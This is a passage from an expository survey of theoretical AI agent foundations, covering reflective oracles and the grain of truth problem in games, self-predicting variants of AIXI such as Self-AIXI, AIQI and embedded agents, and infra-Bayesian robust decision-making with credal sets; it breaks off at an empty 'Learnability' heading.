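where $u$ is the player's expected winnings from each choice. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. To estimate $u$, the machine has to run a model of the world that contains the opponent. That doesn't lead to an endless chain of simulations, because the opponent's program is also just a single call to the oracle.

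Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability $s_2$ by showing heads and $1-s_2$ by showing tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. By the same calculation, the second player's machine outputs 1 with probability $1-s_1$.

Now suppose $s_2$ is above 1/2. The oracle's answer must then make the first player show heads, so $s_1=1$. The second player's machine then never outputs 1, so the oracle's answer makes the second player show tails, and $s_2=0$, which contradicts the assumption. A value of $s_2$ below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, and so does any value of $s_1$ other than 1/2. Both players therefore show heads half the time. Neither player has a rule for randomising, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

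This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove more generally that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium whenever their oracle is reflective, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. These agents treat an opponent as part of the environment, whereas game theory usually starts with a list of players.

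Conversely, if a finite set of $n$ queries concerns machines that each call the oracle at most $B$ times, and only on queries in the set, then there is a game with $n(2B+1)$ players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For ten queries and up to three calls per machine, the game has 70 players, and any method of finding its equilibria can be used.

These agents follow causal decision theory, so in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma they both defect, even if they run the same program. Reflective oracles let them predict each other, but unlike two FairBots, they don't cooperate.

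### The grain of truth problem

The players above know the game and each other's code. A Bayesian player usually knows neither and has to learn how the others behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied endlessly repeated games in which each player gives positive prior weight to what the others actually do and plays its best response to its beliefs. They proved that play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

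The theorem assumes realizability, which is circular in a game. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs, so the other players' beliefs must cover best responses, including best responses to beliefs like their own. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

A small class of strategies that contains its own best responses is easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, take every strategy of the form "cooperate until round $t$, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on", including the one that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs over this class is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move,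 best responses may lie outside it.

Obvious large classes of strategies also fail. If the class consists of all computable strategies, a Bayesian player needs more computing power than any strategy it considers, so its own strategy is not in the class. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy a positive weight.

### A class that contains its own best players

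Leike and colleagues solve the problem by fixing a reflective oracle and defining a class that contains the completion of every environment a machine with this oracle can compute. These environments may contain other players. They show in two stages that the class contains its own Bayesian players.

First, the Bayesian mixture of all these environments is also in the class. Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this property because its forecasts are ratios of lower semicomputable totals, and such ratios need not be lower semicomputable. With a reflective oracle, the machine that computes the mixture can look up its own completed probabilities for the history so far and divide by them.

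Second, the class contains an optimal strategy for each of its environments. A player can calculate the value of each action to any precision, because rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, but exact ties cause the same problem as they do for AIXI. The player therefore queries the oracle about a machine like $E$ in matching pennies. The oracle must return the better action if there is one, and either answer is optimal if the actions are tied.

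Together these results imply that a Bayesian player's own strategy is computable with the oracle, so the class of environments the player considers includes ones that contain such players. The class also includes every computable environment, and if the oracle is limit computable, so is every environment in the class. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs about games with several players.

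*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024; released in 2025) identifies gaps in the 2016 solution. The 2016 solution suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply but did not construct the class of strategies the theorem needs, and it wrongly claimed that all the players must know the others are Bayesian. The later paper constructs the class and proves the result. It also extends reflective oracles from binary outputs to any finite set of symbols, so that players can have different sets of actions. A co-author's announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, says most of the paper spells out what the 2016 version left implicit. The paper's other new result concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour.

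### What the players learn

The results now cover any computable extensive-form game. This includes games that don't repeat the same round, such as a single endless sequence of moves in which players see different things. How well the players do depends on what they know.

| What each player knows | How it chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's strategy | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium, even in positions that never arise |
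| The game, which repeats one round, but not the others' strategies | Bayesian | Play comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the others' strategies | Bayesian | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the others' strategies | Thompson sampling | The chance that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 |

The second result is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mainly about the present round still end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

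The third shows that a grain of truth isn't enough for players who don't know the game. Suppose one player of matching pennies repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first player, who wants to match, wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round by countering the pattern. But each may have a dogmatic prior, the kind that can also trap AIXI. Such a prior gives the true environment positive weight, but the player still expects zero reward forever if it departs from its routine. As long as the routine earns some reward, neither player tests that expectation.

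Thompson sampling breaks such routines. The player picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, then updates its beliefs and picks again. It therefore tries actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. The method works even if the player doesn't initially know that it has opponents.

*Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* credits the 2016 paper with showing that the problem can be solved, but notes that Thompson sampling plays poorly for many long stretches before it converges, and suggests that less drastic exploration might be enough. The standard of success is also lenient, because it compares a player's prospects with the best it could still achieve from its current position. After a player presses Demski's world-destroying button, no action can improve its prospects, so it counts as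 playing optimally from then on.

### Why earlier impossibility proofs do not apply

Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar showed that four natural conditions on a class of strategies conflict. One of them, purity, requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that picks only actions the randomising one takes with more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what machine number $t$ would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it picks an action that the opposing strategy never takes.

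Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions will almost never be worth exactly the same to a player. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, so either the players fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to exploit the other.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how machines that never stop are completed, which gives it enough influence over a player's beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but it shows how heavily the theory relies on the oracle, which has to keep players exactly indifferent whenever their equilibrium requires them to randomise.

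### Predicting only some of the bits

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the same tools to prediction without players. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses, and giving both a deterministic oracle only moves this gap up one level. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is in the same class as its hypotheses, so a hypothesis can depend on the predictor's forecasts.

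This solves a problem with rules that predict only some of the bits in a sequence. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A person would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. But Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to do so if an adversary uses its forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits.

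The reflective predictor always succeeds, and the argument is short:

1. Construct a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits.
2. This hypothesis is in the class, because it is computable from the predictor's forecasts.
3. The predictor never falls further behind a hypothesis in its class than a fixed amount, which depends on how long the hypothesis takes to describe.
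4. The two agree on every odd bit, so the predictor's entire shortfall comes from the even bits.
5. The total shortfall on even bits is therefore finite, and the predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1.

If the limit is 10 bits of log loss, for example, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 10 times, because each such forecast adds at least one bit to its loss.

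The rule may also be vague. For example, it may restrict the chance of a 1 to between 60% and 70% after some histories and leave it unrestricted after others. The probability distributions that fit such a rule form a credal set. Kusum proves that if the data come from any distribution in this set, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. With the same limit of 10 bits, they miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 347 times on average. Lattimore and his co-authors had asked whether such a result holds for rules that give exact probabilities. Kusum answers this for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

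### Calibration and a predictor that contains its class

The reflective predictor is also calibrated on every sequence of bits. If it infinitely often gives a probability near 70% that the next bit is 1, about 70% of those bits are 1s in the long run. If the share were 80% instead, a rival hypothesis could copy the predictor but raise those forecasts slightly, and its advantage would grow without limit. This can't happen, because the rival is in the class. As with traders in a logical induction market, the result requires forecasts to be weighted continuously, with those near the edge of the range counting for less.

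Logical inductors have a similar guarantee if they receive the outcome of each prediction before the next one is due, as Kusum's predictor always does.

Any hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts is in its class. Conversely, Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts at the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. If a hypothesis gives a 1 the probability $q$ after some history, the predictor records this by giving a probability of $(1+q)/3$ at one of these storage points. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers $q$. For instance, 0.6 is stored as 0.533, and 3 × 0.533 − 1 is 0.6, up to rounding.

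Storing all this has little effect on the forecasts, because no sequence passes through more than one storage point. A sequence that begins with 110, for example, cannot begin with 0 or 10. The change therefore affects at most one forecast in any actual sequence, and lowers the probability assigned to that sequence by at most a factor of 3. But recovering a hypothesis requires knowing what the predictor would have forecast after histories that never occurred. It is still unknown whether the usual reflective predictor, without the storage points, also contains its whole class in this sense.

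### Cost, shared oracles and unequal players

No reflective oracle is computable, so no efficient algorithm for one exists. Leike and colleagues call their results purely theoretical, though they hope practical methods could follow from the approximation. Wyeth and Hutter are more positive. A version of AIXI with a limit computable reflective oracle has an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any time with a provisional answer, and nobody has shown that exactly optimal AIXI has one. But a provisional answer comes with no indication of how good it is. Logical inductors share this drawback, but their daily prices are computable.

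Another difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or answer at random with equal probability, and each of these is consistent with the machine's resulting behaviour. Different oracles can likewise select different equilibria of a game. With one oracle, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both keep left, and with another they both keep right. If each driver uses a different one of these oracles, they collide, although each confidently expects to pass safely.

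The theorems about games therefore assume that all players share one oracle, but the theory doesn't explain how they would come to share it. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They consider it more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The problem is also less serious for players that learn. If an opponent doesn't use the oracle, a learner's guarantees should still hold as long as the opponent's behaviour is in the class. A learner can also correct a wrong expectation about other players, provided it can recover from its first mistake.

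The theory also works best for players of roughly equal power. The class includes every computable strategy, so it covers weaker opponents, but an opponent with abilities beyond the shared oracle may fall outside it. *Modeling versus Implementation*, an essay on the uses of such theories, recommends reflective oracles as a model of agents at a similar level of intelligence, possibly including one agent at different times, as long as it doesn't become radically smarter. That condition excludes much of what makes it difficult to trust a successor. Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself, because the model doesn't limit its computing time, so it would gain nothing from a faster processor.

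## Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts how its environment will respond to each action, but not the actions themselves, which it treats as inputs from outside. A reflective oracle lets AIXI consider environments that contain agents like itself, but each hypothesis still predicts only the environment's responses. Several newer agents also predict their own actions.

### One prior over actions and percepts

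The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, and note that people had usually assumed it would fail without proving it. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the next action, $e$ the next percept (an observation and a reward) and $\xi$ the prior. Joint AIXI predicts the percept with probability

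$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(ha)}$$

and plans for the highest expected reward under these predictions.

AIXI's hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts, while joint AIXI's also gain weight by predicting the agent's own actions. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally weighted programs, one that gave the agent a 90% chance of going left and one that gave it 10%. If the agent goes left, the first program becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the agent's forecast of the next percept moves toward the first program's forecast.

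Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes joint AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions joint AIXI would produce, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks those actions.

Their example is a world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the reward always equals the action. Every second bit of the history therefore repeats the one before, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail on such sequences. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward infinitely often falls below a fixed level less than 1. If that level is 0.9, each such round multiplies the probability of the whole record of rewards by at most 0.9, so the probability shrinks to zero. AIXI's own model always gives that record at least the fixed weight it assigns to the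 rule that the reward copies the action. The joint model can therefore do arbitrarily worse than the model it was meant to replace.

Rescaling the prior's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 removes part of the problem. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction the joint model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness.

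The proven failure is therefore narrower than the assumed one. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the sequences that mislead it. Nobody knows whether it would learn to act well in ordinary environments.

### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded agents differ much more from AIXI. In their most extreme model, the world is a machine with a tape, and the agent is some of the bits on that tape, with no separate channel for actions. The machine reads and rewrites the agent's bits by the same rules as all the others, so the agent keeps its policy only as long as those rules don't change it.

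Wyeth and Hutter accept that this definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The definition scores a pattern of bits by the future that follows once the pattern is in place. It doesn't specify what the pattern should compute, and it includes no step where the agent compares two actions. It leaves the choice of pattern to the outside designer that Demski and Garrabrant object to.

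### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps AIXI's actions and percepts but replaces most of its planning with self-prediction. It has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, which it updates on percepts, and a separate mixture of policies it might be following, $\zeta$, which it updates on its own actions. After history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a),$$

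where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected total reward if it does $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

Suppose going left gives a reward of 1, while going right gives no reward but leads to a room with a button that gives 5. If we ignore discounting, AIXI plans both steps and goes right. Self-AIXI goes right only if it predicts that it is likely enough to press the button. If it predicts a 10% chance of pressing it, the expected reward for going right is 0.5, so it goes left.

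Over time, Self-AIXI should learn that it always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Its predictions of its own actions then include one step of planning, so choosing the best action given those predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead. As it learns to predict these choices too, the planning extends to three steps, and so on. Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues point out gaps in the argument.

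The argument assumes that the policies in $\zeta$ include Self-AIXI's own. Catt and colleagues didn't construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues do so with a reflective oracle. The argument also requires a condition on actions the agent doesn't take. The agent's shortfall is the value it would lose by behaving as $\zeta$ predicts instead of optimally. On average, the largest shortfall after any action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, for some positive $\alpha<1/\gamma-1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first can exceed the second by only about 11%. An agent that always goes left violates this condition, because its whole shortfall is in the room it never enters.

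Wyeth and colleagues know of no classes of policies and environments that meet the condition, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that it fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior. An agent doesn't need the condition if it plans further ahead as time goes on. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead make Self-AIXI choose at random with a small probability $\tau$. With two actions and $\tau$ = 10%, each action always has at least a 5% chance, so any run of three actions has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance. If the agent's overall forecast is accurate enough, its predictions of what follows such a run can't be badly wrong. Kim and Lee prove that this version's behaviour is within a small margin of optimal if the classes contain the true environment and the agent's own policy.

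### Predicting rewards without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's main result concerns AIQI, a new agent that has no model of its environment. For each available action, AIQI directly predicts the total discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally chooses at random. Since this total depends on its later actions, AIQI is predicting itself without an explicit self-model.

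The agent can't check a forecast until $H$ steps have passed. It therefore rotates through $N \ge H$ predictors, so that each one receives the result of its last forecast before it makes another.

AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own rewards, which a reflective oracle again makes possible. With suitable settings, its expected future reward then eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best still achievable. For ε = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, AIQI can look 66 steps ahead, cycle through 104 predictors, round reward totals down to thousandths and explore once in 1,000 steps.

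All earlier agents with optimality results for such general environments used an explicit world model, so AIQI shows that one isn't necessary. But AIQI can choose badly when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose its records come from a player who, after going right, presses the button only one time in ten. AIQI learns that going right is worth 0.5, and goes left. AIXI can learn from the same records that the button gives a reward of 5, then go right and press it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks AIXI's general guarantee for such cases. AIQI's guarantee also allows irreversible mistakes to the same extent as the one for Thompson sampling.

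### An agent inside the history it predicts

Self-AIXI's actions teach it about its own policy but nothing about its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent has a single set of beliefs about both. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the whole history of actions and percepts. A universe therefore describes the agent along with everything else, including any other agents. If the agent does $a$ after history $h$, the weight of universe $\lambda$ becomes

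$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes.

Joint AIXI updates in the same way, but its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. A reflective oracle can make this possible. So can the reflective universal inductor, introduced in the same paper, which is a universal predictor that the programs it predicts can use. The agent's predictions of itself and its surroundings then both converge to the truth.

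An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward when the agent forecasts each percept with $\rho(e\mid ha)$, treating its own action as evidence. As in the five-and-ten problem, this conditional probability would be undefined (0/0) if the agent were certain not to take the action. The theory therefore requires $\rho$ to give every history a positive probability. Including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to ensure this.

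The action is informative about other agents if they resemble the one choosing. For a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, the theory measures this functional similarity as

$$\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose an agent has one of eight equally likely policies, and another agent is certain to have the same one. Each matching pair of policies has a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/64 under independent beliefs, so the similarity is $\log_2 8$ = 3 bits. The limit on the agent's total prediction loss falls from 6 bits to 3. If the similarity is zero in every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Under Solomonoff's prior, the average similarity is always positive, because a world with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

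### Twins who don't know they are twins

Suppose two such agents, with identical priors, repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Each considers only its payoff in the current round, so possible retaliation doesn't affect its choice. The agents are copies, but each is uncertain whether the other is a copy or a stranger with an independently chosen policy.

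Let $s$ be the probability that the other is a copy, and $p$ the probability that a stranger would cooperate. If the agent cooperates, a copy does too, so the other cooperates with probability $s+(1-s)p$. If the agent defects, only a stranger might cooperate, with probability $(1-s)p$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2s+2(1-s)p,\qquad \text{defect: } 1+2(1-s)p.$$

Cooperating is therefore better exactly when $s$ is above 1/2.

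If each agent starts with $s = 0.1$, the odds that the other is a copy are 1 to 9, and both defect. Suppose a stranger would have matched each of the first four defections with probability 1/2. Each match then doubles the odds, so after four rounds they are 16 to 9 and $s$ is 0.64. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

This depends on the prior. If the prior for a stranger's policy instead puts a fifth of its weight on policies that always defect against a defector, shared defections cannot raise the odds above 5 to 9, and both agents defect forever. With that prior, they eventually cooperate only if $s$ starts above 1/6.

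### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium here, because either player could get 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two alternatives to Nash equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. Suppose twins play a single round, and each assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. Each expects a payoff of 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, these expectations stay the same and the agents become certain that both will cooperate, which they do.

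An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to share a way of judging actions that none of them takes. Kinship or a common design may limit which universes are possible, and the agents share a prior over the possible ones. When an agent considers an action that its policy rules out, it infers that taking the action would mean it is in a different universe, and it uses the shared prior to predict the consequences. If the two players are identical in every possible universe, one player's defection implies that the other defects too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the prior instead keeps the other player's policy fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

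In repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves, agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same prior, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

When agents must also learn the rewards, the subjective equilibrium concept rules out almost nothing. Any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs, because an agent can predict itself perfectly and still hold the dogmatic beliefs that trap AIXI.

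### Which agents include themselves

The table compares the agents by what they predict and by whether their actions affect their beliefs about the world. "Embedded agent" means the one from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

| Agent | What it predicts | Does its own action change its beliefs about the world? | Can its hypotheses cover its own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | No | No |
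| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Yes | No |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own policy, separately | No | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| AIQI | Its own future rewards | It has no separate beliefs about the world | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Embedded agent | Actions and percepts together | Yes | Yes |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that AIXI can't consider itself embedded or allow for other AIXI agents, and says the embedded agent addresses both problems. That is fair as to what the agent can represent, but it still alternates between actions and percepts through fixed channels, as AIXI does. Only Orseau and Ring's agent has no such channels, and their definition gives it no way to choose.

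### Correlation and influence

A causal decision theorist would object that the embedded agent mistakes correlation for influence. In each universe of the repeated games above, the players choose independently, given the history. One twin's choice is evidence about the other's but has no effect on it. A causal agent would instead update its beliefs on percepts but not on its own choice of action, and under that rule both twins defect.

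*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends using evidence because it allows cooperation, it suits current machine-learning models, and the correlations are real. AI systems built from the same base model, or trained on similar tasks, behave alike, and an agent that ignores this predicts less well. Averaged over the agent's own prior, forecasts that allow for similarity are never worse than forecasts that treat the agent and its environment as independent.

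An outside observer may also be unable to tell the causal and evidential agents apart. In more general environments, an agent with no beliefs about similarity may suspect that its environment copies its moves. Two such agents playing the repeated dilemma end up cooperating if they suspect this strongly enough. Each falsely believes that its choice causes the other's, and nothing it observes contradicts this belief.

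These replies justify using one's own action to make forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts should guide the choice, which Lewis denied in the case of the twins. The paper also acknowledges that the formal measure of similarity counts any correlation in the prior, whether or not it comes from a shared algorithm. In the Smoking Lesion case, a prior that links smoking with the lesion could lead the agent to abstain for no benefit. To avoid this, the theory would have to separate correlations due to shared computation from all others. Functional decision theory attempts this, but the paper sets it aside as too hard to formalise for agents that act over many steps.

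## Robust optimisation with sets of hypotheses

The agents that can represent themselves rely on devices such as reflective oracles, which no program can compute. An embedded agent can instead ask less of its hypotheses. It can hold a set of models that agree about what it knows and differ about everything else. Robust optimisation means choosing the policy with the best worst case over such a set:

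$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Here $C$ is the set of models, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$ is the expected utility of following policy $\pi$ if $\mu$ is the true model.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change before every pull, in ways the agent can't predict. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so a robust agent always pulls arm 2. At worst, its chance of a payout on each pull is 0.3 lower than it would be with arm 1, which happens if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. If it always pulled arm 1, its chance could be 0.5 lower than with arm 2, which happens if the true probabilities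 are 0.3 and 0.8.

A Bayesian agent needs a prior over these probabilities before it can choose. With a uniform prior, the arms average 0.5 and 0.6, so the Bayesian agent also pulls arm 2. But if arm 1's range were 0.3 to 1, its average would be 0.65 and the Bayesian agent would switch to arm 1. The robust agent would stay with arm 2, because arm 1's worst case would still be 0.3.

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about uncertainty that nobody can measure with probabilities, now known as Knightian uncertainty. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing by the worst case over a set of probability distributions, a rule they called maxmin expected utility. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, applied the idea to Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a robust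 Markov decision process, each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) say in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most work on learning in these processes assumes that an agent trains in an accurate simulation and that the real world differs from it only by a limited amount. An agent much smaller than its world has no accurate simulation of it to train in.

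### Hypotheses that leave things out

Appel and Kosoy consider realizability unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, and Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the failure of realizability as the main reason for replacing Bayesian hypotheses. Even an agent that isn't embedded in its world would face this problem if that world contained other agents as complex as itself.

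A partial hypothesis can be true even when every complete one is false. Suppose an agent bets $1 at even odds on each bit of a sequence of the kind Kusum's reflective predictor can learn, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before and the odd-numbered bits are too complex to model. Any complete hypothesis will be wrong about the odd bits. The partial hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits repeat, and it is true because it contains the true distribution.

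The agent can choose good bets using only this set. Betting on an odd bit loses $1 in the worst case, so the agent declines. Betting on an even bit wins $1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent takes that bet. It therefore makes $1 every two bits, whatever process generates the odd bits.

Vanessa Kosoy earlier studied such partial hypotheses, which she called incomplete models. Her method generalises logical induction. Given a countable list of incomplete models, its forecasts come to satisfy every model on the list that is true. This result covers only forecasts, but in 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, extended the approach to agents that act and named it infra-Bayesianism.

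### Credal sets

Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls, and you know only that at most 25 are red. Your credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability from 0 to 0.25. A ticket that pays $1 if you draw a black ball has an expected value of at least 75 cents, while the expected value of a ticket that pays $1 for a red ball could be as low as zero.

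Requiring a set of hypotheses to be convex does not change the worst-case expected utility. Adding all the mixtures makes the set convex, and the expected utility under a mixture is never lower than under its worst component.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold many credal sets at once, with a prior probability for each. If hypothesis $i$ has credal set $C_i$ and weight $w_i$, a policy is worth

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in C_i}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U].$$

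The agent averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian would, and takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. If every set contains a single distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

### The constant that keeps plans consistent

Updating a set of models is harder than updating one. Suppose one model gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each model separately, it loses the information that the first model predicted the observation 50 times better. It can keep that information by multiplying each model by the probability it gave the observation and not scaling the result back up. But the second model then has a weight of only 0.01, so everything looks nearly worthless under it, and a search for the worst case will tend to pick it.

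Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), uses a coin game to show what is missing. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two worlds it is in. In the Copy world, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads world, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent can't randomise. The table compares the two best plans, which both say "tails" when the coin lands tails.

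| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers always saying "tails". If the coin lands heads, the agent keeps both worlds, because heads had probability 1/2 in each. Saying "heads" then gets 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" gets 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

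The solution is to add a constant to each model for what the agent would have earned if it had observed something else. Here tails has probability one half and contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" after heads is then worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

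In general, each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$ of a weighted distribution and a constant, which assigns a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair changes to

$$\big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf{1}_L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,U]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 if $L$ happens and 0 otherwise. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, and the second adds the value of those that are not. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change the ranking of its options.

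This consistency requires the agent's beliefs after an observation to depend on its utility, which is included in the constant $b$, whereas a Bayesian's beliefs don't depend on what it wants. The agent also has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose. One critic asked why an agent that has seen heads should still care about the tails branch. The same dispute arises in counterfactual mugging, where an infra-Bayesian agent pays, like an updateless one. The theory's developers answer that its guarantees concern plans judged from the start, so an agent that abandons its plan may lose those guarantees.

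### Learnability

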